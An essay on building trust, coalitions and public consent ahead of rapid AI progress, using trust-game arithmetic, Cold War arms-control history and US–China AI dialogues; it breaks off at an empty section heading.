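# Trust, coalitions and public consent as preparation for rapid AI progress

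## The case for social preparation and the two objections it faces

Social preparation for rapid AI progress is the work of building relationships, coalitions, lines of communication and public consent before anyone needs them. Some people think it matters because even an excellent plan can be impossible to carry out without it. In a hypothetical case, a government learns that it and a rival are both close to building AI systems that neither could control. It asks for help from an AI advisor, a system able to give expert analysis and strategic advice at or above the level of the best humans. Within an hour, the government has an excellent plan for a joint halt, with terms the rival ought to accept and a method for checking that both sides keep them. But nobody on the other side will take the head of government's call, and the allies whose help the halt would need have promised nothing. Voters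 have never heard of the idea, and many of them suspect a trick.

The AI advisor has supplied the intellectual analysis, meaning research, plans and policy designs for problems that rapid AI progress may bring. It has not supplied a trusted channel, a coalition or public buy-in. A trusted channel is a line of communication whose messages the other side will answer and believe in a crisis. A coalition is a set of allies, companies or domestic groups already committed to acting together. Public buy-in is informed and lasting public acceptance of a course of action, as distinct from momentary approval in a poll. Advocates of social preparation argue that all three take years to build, and that even a very capable AI advisor could not produce them on demand. If they are right, somebody has to start building them well before the crisis, and some of the people who now prepare for advanced AI by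 writing papers should perhaps do that instead.

Preparation is urgent because of a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research and progress speeds up sharply, perhaps fitting decades of change into a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year. As of March 2025, it estimated that AI research effort was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, because models of a given ability were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year while the computing power available to run them grew about two and a half times. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect total research effort to rise sharply, producing a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

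To show how this would affect politics, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The replay understates the problem, because it speeds up people as well as machines. In a second version, technology advances as it really did but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so people would have to do all their meeting, learning, arguing and changing their minds in that time.

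### Will AI make early work worthless?

The obsolescence objection is that AI will soon redo whatever people do now, better and faster, so much of today's research looks like wasted effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some kinds of work. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, they say, someone who searches for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until the new methods arrive, after which the early efforts are "swamped".

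Writers on AI strategy have applied the same reasoning to their own field. In *Which questions can't we punt*, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and a co-author (2026) ask what humans need to understand before humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times today's level. They guess that this will take about five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen. They think questions that will come up only later, such as how to divide the galaxies or what legal order would suit superintelligent agents, should wait unless there is a particular reason to work on them now.

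How large a discount this implies depends on how likely the later help is. A commenter on the essay worked through a simple case. Let V be the value that work on some question would have if AI never contributed to it. Suppose that with probability p AI does more than a hundred times as much work on the question before anyone needs the answer, so that today's work keeps less than a hundredth of its value, and that otherwise AI adds nothing appreciable. The expected value of working now is then at most

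(1 − p)V + pV/100,

which comes to about half of V when p is 50% and about a tenth of V when p is 90%. The commenter concluded that researchers should treat the discount as one factor among several, because one topic is quite often more than twice as valuable as another to begin with.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but thought that p could easily exceed 90% for problems that arise late. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. The commenter still doubted that such confidence was often justified, because AI might become good at engineering well before it became good at conceptual work, and people outside the leading laboratories might lack access to the tools. The answer might also be needed sooner than expected,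 since others would need time to get used to the idea.

That last doubt concerns persuasion, which is where social preparation would have to differ from analysis. The formula applies to a relationship or a coalition as well as to a research paper, but p is now the probability that a great deal of AI effort, arriving late, produces a rival willing to talk or a public that consents. If p were 20%, early work would keep about 80% of its value. The argument for social preparation is in effect a claim that p is low, but nobody has measured it.

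### Can anyone tell whether early work helps?

The other objection would hold even if AI advisors never arrived. People who work early on the problems of an intelligence explosion cannot tell whether their work helps, because the events it prepares for have not happened. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, makes this no-feedback objection in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). He considers the dangers that would remain if engineers had solved the alignment problem and could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. These include misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence. He calls them problems "where you have no idea how much progress you're making". Comparable questions in philosophy have seen very little progress in 300 years, and he expects no meaningful progress in the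 next ten. Even if researchers got lucky and solved one of these problems, the others would remain, and failure at any one could be catastrophic.

Two problems are mixed together here. Philosophical work is hard to grade even when it is finished. Experts can tell Kant from an undergraduate, as Dickens remarks, but it is less clear whether they can tell if Kant is better than Hume. Preparation for a future event is hard to grade because the event hasn't happened yet. A hotline between two capitals has the second problem but hardly any of the first, since everyone will know what success looks like when someone calls.

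Readers of the essay questioned how widely even the philosophical complaint applies. One commenter thought it applied only to moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. They saw AI systems' concern for animals as more a governance problem, and gradual disempowerment as a problem for campaigns. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the obsolescence objection, arguing that if people can make progress on these problems, human-level AI can too. The same reader agreed that the community had plenty of researchers and too few people doing other things, but suspected that many of those other things would not be very useful either.

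Dickens himself considers four alternatives to direct research:

- research into which approach would help most with all the problems at once, which he thinks soon stops paying because at some point one has to choose;
- a pause in frontier AI development until people know how to solve the problems;
- building AI of roughly human level, using it to work on the problems, and holding off from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in the meantime;
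- research on how to steer a superintelligent system towards solving the problems itself, about which he is doubtful, partly because nobody can judge philosophical output well enough to train a machine on it.

On balance Dickens favours the pause, because he has stronger doubts about the alternatives. He is not confident that a pause is achievable, or that it would help, since most people do not care about subjects like AI welfare and might not use the extra time to think about them. He also says that the plan to build human-level AI and go no further depends on stopping before an intelligence explosion, and that anyone who favours that plan should be laying the groundwork for a pause today.

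He does not say what that groundwork is, but a pause across countries would require rival governments to reach and trust an agreement, companies to comply, and voters to accept the drawbacks. His essay about the futility of research therefore ends by recommending what is effectively social preparation. It is not obvious that this recommendation escapes his own complaint, because a campaigner can count signatures and meetings but has little way of knowing whether a government will pause when that means giving up a lead.

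### Time lags

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the obsolescence objection by asking which work resembles the search for drugs. Some dangers will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. For example, people might use moderately capable AI to seize power and then control whatever comes next. Some opportunities will close early, including bargains that rivals would strike only while neither knows who will win the race. And some work takes a long time no matter how intelligent the people or machines doing it are.

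Their main example of a long delay is international agreement. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, they write, "in ways that wouldn't necessarily be dramatically sped up by superintelligence". Human learning is another example. If people remain in charge, they will keep making enormous decisions based partly on what they already know and believe, which may not change fast enough to keep up with events. Leadership also changes slowly. Political terms last for years, chief executives tend to stay for about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or more. The leaders in place when superintelligence arrives will probably have been chosen through the old, slow procedures.

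Some of these delays are firmer than others. The law sets terms of office, so better advice won't bring an election forward in a country that keeps to its calendar. The time politicians need to learn is more flexible, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves propose AI tutors for them. The claim about treaties matters most for the opening example, but it is the least secure. They hedge it twice, with "necessarily" and "dramatically", and don't examine any actual negotiation to see why it took years. Some of that time is spent on drafting and haggling, which an AI advisor might shorten considerably, and the same paper imagines AI diplomats brokering deals between rivals. But if each side spends most of the time watching how the other behaves, faster drafting will save little.

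MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that decision-makers may be slow to use good advice from an AI advisor because they do not know or trust the technology, or because they expect to dislike the advice. As they point out, officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet they choose advisors largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. The head of government in the opening example believed the plan, and that trust would also have taken some preparation.

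The general point predates this debate. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord weighed considerations that bear on when to do such work. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence however many workers are available, is a reason to begin. An intelligence explosion would supply a vast number of extra workers, so social preparation is worth starting early to the extent that its steps must happen in sequence and at a human pace.

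### What research leaves behind besides answers

Analysis and social preparation overlap more than the argument so far suggests, because people who write papers together also get to know one another. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built on this fact in *AI Governance* (2020), which proposed a two-stage "asset-decision model" of research. Research first produces assets, and later a general, diplomat, chief executive or head of state draws on them to make a decision well. These assets can be technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, or advisors with credibility and the right connections.

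Within this scheme, Dafoe contrasts two views of why research is worth funding. On the "product model", research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions, as with research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what the useful result would be. On the "field building model", it is valuable mostly because it enlarges a field and improves its members' insight, expertise, connections and authority. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product. He gave the product a larger share for technical AI safety research, though still less than half.

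Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He predicts that any attempt to write the plan many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. People can still build "competence, capacity, and credibility" beforehand, so that they can write the plan when the time comes. He compares the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. When governments tried to arrange it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, shifts in American opinion and the character of a few individuals. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves,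 who had run the Manhattan Project, almost derailed it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts need wide knowledge, a readiness to adapt it, and trusted access to whoever holds power at the time.

The history supports Dafoe only in part. Oppenheimer had both the knowledge and a good deal of access, and international control failed anyway. The 80% is also a personal estimate that Dafoe does not derive from anything, and he made it in 2020, before AI could give useful answers to strategic questions. Competence is the quality on his list that an AI advisor could most easily supply, so the obsolescence objection applies to a large part of his 80% as well as to the written product. Credibility and access are less exposed to it because they depend on what other people think of someone. Dafoe also allows that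 the product model fits better once a problem has become clear and urgently needs a written solution, such as a constitution for a new institution, although even then he expects the experts' unwritten knowledge to matter.

He adds that the best way to build the field may still be to aim at good research, much as governments award scientific grants on merit but justify them by the trained people and networks that result. Someone who tried to gain standing without having anything to say would probably have little success.

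### Who makes the claim

Few of these writers say outright that social preparation must come early and that AI could not replace it. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht comes closest. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, which discusses how human-level AI might spread through an advanced economy, he writes that "trust must be built far in advance", along with bargains and assurances for the people who stand to lose. He adds that reaching superintelligence quickly would not solve the political problem, except on a very extreme view of what such a system could do, because a period of fear beforehand could damage the institutions needed to share the benefits. He draws an analogy with civilian nuclear power, where he thinks the most important energy policy work of 1955 would have been dealing with the politics early. He does not try to show how long trust takes to build.

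Other sources make the claim only in part or by implication. MacAskill and Moorhouse assert that treaties take a long time to agree, but only imply the same about trust between governments. Forethought, the research organisation that published their paper, has since proposed a coalition of machine-learning researchers in *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, arguing that these researchers will lose most of their leverage over AI companies once AI does the research. That argument rests on a deadline, and would hold even if a coalition took only a week to form. Dafoe wrote about experts and their standing, and said little about voters.

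The most telling support for starting early comes from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, because they are so ready to postpone everything else. They make an exception for coalitions and for buy-in to important ideas, which, if they form early, "may well persist for some way into the AI transition". They also warn against assuming that everyone will be quick to defer to AI advice on strategy. One of their readers went further and named coalition building among the activities that are "lead-time-constrained", meaning that they take a long time however good the thinking behind them is. But the argument for starting now needs something like the claim that coalitions cannot form late, which is stronger than the claim that early ones last.

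A diplomatic channel, a coalition of companies and a consenting public are so different that there is no reason to expect the same verdict on all three. For each, it matters whether an AI advisor could help people create it quickly once a crisis had begun, and whether anyone can judge its quality beforehand.

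## Why trust between rivals takes time to build

In the opening example, nobody on the other side would take the head of government's call. Even if somebody had answered, the message would have helped little unless the listener believed it. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2007), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). Two governments can detest each other and still have this kind of trust. Mistrust can also be correct, and Kydd thinks it usually was during the Cold War because he judges that the Soviet Union could not be trusted.

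### A game of trust

Suppose that two governments have signed an agreement, and each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to keep it (cooperate) or cheat (defect). A trustworthy government likes it best when both sides keep the agreement. An untrustworthy one would rather cheat while the other side complies. Their payoffs might look like this:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
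|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy government cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Trustworthy government defects | 2 | 1 |
| Untrustworthy government cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy government defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a trustworthy government believes, with probability p, that the other side is also trustworthy and so will cooperate. It can expect 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from defecting. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p must be at least 1/2. An untrustworthy government expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so it defects whatever it believes about the other side.

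Suppose both governments are trustworthy, but each puts p at 0.4. Each expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so both cheat on an agreement they wanted to keep. Each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

In practice, cooperation requires more trust than it seems to, because even a trustworthy rival will cooperate only if it trusts you. If there is an 80% chance that the rival is trustworthy, but only a 60% chance that a trustworthy rival would trust you enough to cooperate, then the probability p that it cooperates is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and defecting is still the better choice. An AI advisor could do this calculation instantly, but estimating p would be much harder, because an untrustworthy government has every reason to hide that it can't be trusted.

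### How acts change beliefs

Governments learn about each other's motives mainly from what they do. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. After each act,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a trustworthy party would do this ÷ chance that an untrustworthy party would).

If p starts at 0.2, the odds that the rival is trustworthy are 1 to 4. Suppose the rival does something that a trustworthy party is twice as likely to do as an untrustworthy one. The odds double to 1 to 2, and p rises to 1/3. A second act of the same kind makes the odds even, so p reaches 1/2 and cooperation becomes worthwhile.

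Such an act is a costly signal. A trustworthy party is more likely to perform it than an untrustworthy one, so it is evidence of trustworthiness. A speech about peace usually isn't, because a government planning to cheat would give the same speech. The likelihood ratio for the speech is one, so repeating it doesn't change the odds, and p would stay at 0.2 even if an AI advisor drafted a thousand such assurances overnight.

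A breach can move the odds much further than a good act. If the rival commits a breach that is eight times more likely from an untrustworthy party, even odds become 1 to 8 and p falls from 1/2 to about 0.11, lower than where it began. It would take three more good acts just to return to 1/2. If a government had seen five good acts before the breach, however, its odds would have been 8 to 1, and the breach would only have lowered them to even. This is a reason to keep building trust after there is enough for today's agreement.

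This arithmetic doesn't include time. An act four times as likely from a trustworthy party as from an untrustworthy one would have raised p from 0.2 to 0.5 in a single step. Building trust takes time because the acts have to happen, the other side has to observe them, and they must be separate pieces of evidence. A government that dismantles ten missiles on one order has shown its rival only one decision. The rival will learn more from what the government does next year, when cheating has become more tempting or someone else is in charge.

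### How big the first step should be

A state can signal that it is trustworthy by taking steps that require an expansionist government to give up more than a peaceful one, such as cutting its offensive forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or joining an institution that limits what it can do. But the peaceful government still takes a risk, since its rival may exploit the gesture. "Offensive realists", scholars who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that this risk makes reassurance nearly impossible, because any gesture small enough for a frightened government to make safely is also one that an aggressive government could fake.

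Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, replied that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Suppose the governments play the game above twice, with the first round worth a fraction α of the second, and each will cooperate in the second round only with a rival that cooperated in the first. An untrustworthy government that poses as trustworthy gives up α in the first round and expects to gain 2p by cheating in the second. It gains nothing overall by posing if α is at least 2p. A trustworthy government that cooperates in the first round expects to do α(1 − 2p) worse in that round than if it had defected, and to gain 2p from cooperation in the second. It will take the risk if α is no more than 2p/(1 − 2p).

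When p is 0.2, the first step should therefore be worth between 40% and 67% of the later one. When p is 0.1, the range is 20% to 25%, and when p is 0.05, it is 10% to about 11%. A suitable first step always exists in this game, as Kydd says, but the range shrinks so quickly that deeply suspicious governments would have to judge the stakes and each other's suspicions more precisely than they probably could, though an AI advisor might help.

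Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory at Purdue University. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and paid them according to the same payoffs, in thirds of a dollar. In each two-round game, the computer paired two players at random and privately told each one whether their incentives were trustworthy or untrustworthy. Each player knew only the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. After the first round, the players guessed each other's type, then played the second.

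The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was cheap, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, and when it was most expensive they made nearly 85%. Since about half of all players were trustworthy, they were at most one and a half times as likely as the others to cooperate in the first case, and between five and six times as likely in the second. My ratio of two is plausible for students playing for small sums, though nobody knows the figure for governments.

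Cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicts. Among pairs in which both players were trustworthy, at most 54% cooperated in the second round, even with high initial trust and well-chosen stakes. With low initial trust, 60% to 80% of such pairs failed to cooperate. When cooperating in the first round had the higher expected payoff, trustworthy players still defected 43% of the time. For instance, with high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times as much as the second, a player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting. The players who defected in these favourable conditions did not improve with practice, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated.

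Trust often failed among these players even though they had no elections or ratification to wait for. Some were too pessimistic, a mistake that good advice could correct if they believed it. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced policymakers might do better than students, but the students knew the exact payoffs and odds, which governments do not know.

Whether a rival believes a signal may depend on more than what the sender gives up to send it. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on reassurance between adversaries, argues that policymakers look for signs that the other side's leaders have put their own political position at risk by loosening their control over domestic politics. Leaders have to take that kind of risk themselves, even when an advisor recommends it.

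### Why a breach counts for more

The eightfold breach in the example was an assumption, but there is evidence that people do react more strongly to bad news than to good news. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that public conflict over risk comes from distrust, which social and technological changes reinforce, rather than from public ignorance. In his research on nuclear energy, negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones. He used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

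Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also looked at people's prior beliefs, since someone who already dislikes a product may accept bad news about it more easily. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust made a difference. Existing trust may therefore survive some bad news.

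The odds formula predicts both results. Good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness because untrustworthy parties often behave well in order to be believed, while a breach is strong evidence against it because trustworthy parties seldom have a reason to cheat. Someone who starts at odds of 32 to 1 will still be at 4 to 1, with p at 0.8, after a breach that cuts the odds eightfold. Trust can therefore be fragile when new and fairly sturdy when old even if people are rational. However, all these studies asked members of the public about industries and regulators. Intelligence agencies watching a rival may weigh news differently, and a suspicious agency could well judge the rival more harshly.

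### What faster thinking saves

Suppose that an accord takes 36 months from the first proposal to the point where both sides rely on it. Officials spend 12 of those months on analysis, drafting and bargaining. For the other 24 they wait for votes, for ratification, and for enough observed compliance to believe that the other side means it. If AI makes the first kind of work s times faster, the total is

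24 + 12/s months.

Drafting ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to 25.2, and drafting a hundred times faster would cut it to 24.1. Even instant drafting would save only a third of the time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When only part of a job gets faster, the rest soon accounts for nearly all the time.

Shortening the wait would save much more time. Verification means checking that the other side keeps an agreement without having to take its word. If better verification cut the 24 months to 6, the accord would take 18 months with no help from AI on the drafting, or 7.2 months if AI also made the drafting ten times faster. Better verification can shorten the wait because a thorough inspection provides stronger evidence than a brief look from a distance. An inspection result that is four times as likely if a party is trustworthy than if it isn't provides as much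 evidence as two observations that are each twice as likely.

The months in this example are hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on how they are split between thinking and waiting. If officials spent 24 months thinking and 12 waiting, a tenfold speed-up in thinking would cut the total from 36 months to 14.4. Some of the waiting can also be shortened. The United States Senate approved the 1963 test-ban treaty about seven weeks after it was signed, so legislators can move quickly when they want to. That treaty is also one of the best-known examples of rivals reaching a fast agreement.

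### The twelve-day treaty

According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, negotiators in Moscow agreed on 25 July 1963, after only 12 days of talks, to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban Missile Crisis had taken place nine months earlier. The negotiators seem to have either reached agreement without trust or built it quickly.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been arguing over a test ban for years. According to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), the Soviet Union at first wanted a ban together with a disarmament agreement. Britain and the United States also tied the two together until March 1959, five months after formal talks opened in Geneva, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The talks then stalled over inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that they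 collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, resumed under President Kennedy in 1961, and soon stalled again. At the 341st session, described in Time's *Ho Hum*, the American delegate was still insisting on inspection, and his Soviet counterpart offered a four-paragraph treaty without any.

The final talks also show little sign of growing trust. When they began on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections and told the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would permit none. The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* shows that the envoys said their governments would accept a ban in three environments without inspection. The two sides thus left out underground tests, the part of the problem that required inspectors on Soviet soil.

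In the game, this reduces the loss from being cheated. Suppose a government that cooperates alone gets 0.8 instead of 0, because it soon notices the other side's explosions and can resume its own tests. Cooperation is then worthwhile when 3p + 0.8(1 − p) ≥ 1 + p, so p need only reach 1/6. Governments that start with p at 0.2 can sign at once. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak took a similar view of negotiation. E-International Relations quotes him as saying that the real question was whether some agreement would leave both sides better off, and that trust was irrelevant.

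An AI advisor might be very good at finding agreements that need little trust, but the agreement reached in 1963 had already been proposed. The United States had proposed a phased ban on nuclear tests, starting with atmospheric ones, in February 1960, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961. It took another 22 months for Moscow to want one. The missile crisis may have helped to change minds, and so may a shared interest in restraining other countries. During the talks, Time's *The Spirit of Moscow* pointed out that a treaty would put the onus of defying it on France and China. Harriman's standing may have mattered too, since Khrushchev already knew and respected him. One case is not enough to tell how much each factor mattered, but none of them was better analysis.

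The quick agreement also had drawbacks. The National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University, describes the limited treaty as a sign of the deeper failure to agree on a comprehensive ban, and notes that the treaty made underground testing routine. Forty years later, the United States had still not ratified a comprehensive treaty. Verifying a joint halt to AI development might be more like detecting underground tests than atmospheric ones, since companies train AI systems inside buildings that a rival cannot easily enter.

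### Reagan and Gorbachev

Trust helps explain why Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty abolished a class of nuclear missiles and allowed each side's inspectors to live on the other's territory. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) describe how unlikely the treaty had looked. Talks began in 1982, but the Soviet side walked out after NATO deployed new missiles in Europe. It returned in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. Reagan privately expected him to be "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

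Some officials in Reagan's first administration had made it almost impossible for Moscow to earn their trust. They accused it of violating earlier arms agreements, and when it appeared to comply, they assumed it was hiding its cheating. In terms of the odds formula, they thought a trustworthy and an untrustworthy Soviet Union would look the same, so nothing they saw could change their minds. Wheeler and colleagues quote Allan Krass, who observed in 1985 that under such assumptions, verification would lead only to demands for more verification and to greater distrust.

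Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, where each promised that his side would not "seek military superiority". This was only talk, and Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that nothing had changed in the military confrontation, though he sensed a turning point. Later Soviet actions provided stronger evidence. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, which was politically risky at home but gave the United States no military advantage. In 1987 the Soviet government accepted an American proposal for inspections at "any time and place". According to the National Security Archive, this surprised the Americans, and the Soviets were willing to go even further. The surprise suggests that the Soviet acceptance was informative, because American officials had not expected a government with something to hide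 to agree.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that trust came before the inspections. A government that admits foreign inspectors makes itself vulnerable, and they think Gorbachev accepted this because he had come to believe in Reagan's good intentions. They call this change of mind necessary for the treaty but not sufficient. The opposite view is that governments use verification because they don't trust each other, which is how the Obama administration presented its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If Wheeler and colleagues are right, the 7.2-month figure for an accord is too optimistic, since the two sides would need some trust before agreeing to the inspections that shorten the wait.

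Historians disagree about how much credit the personal relationship deserves. Bernd Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, thinks the missiles would never have been removed without it. Stephan Kieninger emphasises the role of George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who helped the two leaders build up good experiences of each other. But Shultz also believed that Moscow would not reduce its arsenal unless NATO deployed its own missiles first. On that account, Soviet interests had shifted before the leaders met. Kydd's judgement of the earlier Cold War suggests another possibility, that the Soviet Union became more trustworthy when its leadership changed. In that case, an earlier campaign to build American trust would have led Americans to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was trustworthy.

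Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other within about two years of first meeting, which is quick by diplomatic standards. The earlier years of contact between their countries gave them negotiators who knew the issues, but also a long list of accusations about broken agreements, so it is not clear that those years helped on balance. Even two years may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. The INF Treaty was signed 33 months after Gorbachev took office, and at the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, that period would contain more than 27 years of technological change.

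## Channels between the United States and China

Reagan and Gorbachev needed 25 months to get from their first meeting to a treaty. The American and Chinese governments have moved faster on AI, at least in what they have agreed to. In May 2026 their leaders agreed to hold talks, and in September they agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. If the line works, they will have built in months something like the trusted channel that the head of government in the opening example lacked. But it will only be useful if someone answers it and believes the message, which governments have often found harder to achieve than installing the equipment.

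### How an idea gets from outsiders to officials

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 talks bring together people outside government, usually scholars and former officials, and Track 1.5 talks mix the two groups. A retired official can suggest an idea without committing her government, while a serving official's suggestion commits it to some extent, because the other side may treat the idea as an offer and her opponents at home may treat it as a concession.

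The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. Two participants, the former White House officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discuss it in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says that the participants look for possible overlap between the two governments' policies, while the governments keep "total deniability". Officials can later adopt some of the ideas or ignore them all.

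Suppose an American scholar suggests at a private meeting that each government should warn the other when a dangerous AI model escapes from a laboratory. Her Chinese counterpart objects that a warning would reveal to a rival what the laboratory was building. They agree that the warning should describe only the symptoms to look for, and each takes the proposal to officials at home. The officials send complaints back through the scholars without admitting any interest in the idea. If the complaints are minor, an official eventually proposes the scheme as her own.

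Edelman says officials need this help because they don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies". He also says that Track II can never claim better access than officials have, and hopes that it contributes better ideas. If its value lies in its ideas, Track II is more vulnerable to the objection that AI will make it obsolete, since an AI advisor could write the 50-page study overnight. It would be harder for the advisor to learn which of the other side's objections are serious and who in the other capital could overrule them, because people tend to reveal such things only to someone they know.

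Unofficial talks also need official authorisation. At a Brookings event in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan argued that official talks matter because they give a "green light from the top" in China, after which others in the system know they may take part.

### The unofficial talks

By Hass's account, some meetings of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue seemed to achieve nothing, and then a later one would achieve a good deal. The dialogue continued through the last part of the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the start of the second Trump administration, though relations between the two governments were often bad. Both sides worried that AI could contribute to a war neither wanted, and that terrorists or criminals might use it to attack computer systems or make biological weapons.

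The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England in October 2023. Later meetings were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The participants are mostly scientists from China, North America and Europe, and they publish signed statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI development. Among other things, they said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction.

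Participants who sign a public statement give up the deniability that makes Track II talks useful for exploring a bargain. In return, American officials can see what prominent Chinese scientists are willing to say in public, which is some evidence of what Beijing will tolerate but weak evidence of what it will do. Neither government adopted the red lines, and more than two years later American commentators were still arguing that official talks should leave such limits for later.

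### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on their technology companies. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, put more weight on who attended. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

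Better preparation might have prevented both problems, and it would have taken months at most. But Chinese officials may have sent diplomats because they wanted to complain about export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. In that case, more preparation would only have revealed the disagreement sooner. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was in its fifth year by then, and Hass and other participants knew a good deal about how to prepare such meetings. Their knowledge either did not reach this meeting's organisers or did not help them.

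Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people, and not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They did so despite what had happened in Geneva and Beijing's decision in July 2024 to suspend nuclear arms-control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. MacCarthy and Schonander say agreement was relatively easy because each government already thought it unwise to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the policy's announcement.

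The Lima statement was hardly a better signal of trustworthiness than a speech about peace, since nobody outside a nuclear command system can easily check who or what controls it. The statement did give the two sides wording that later officials could extend.

### From Mythos to the September agreement

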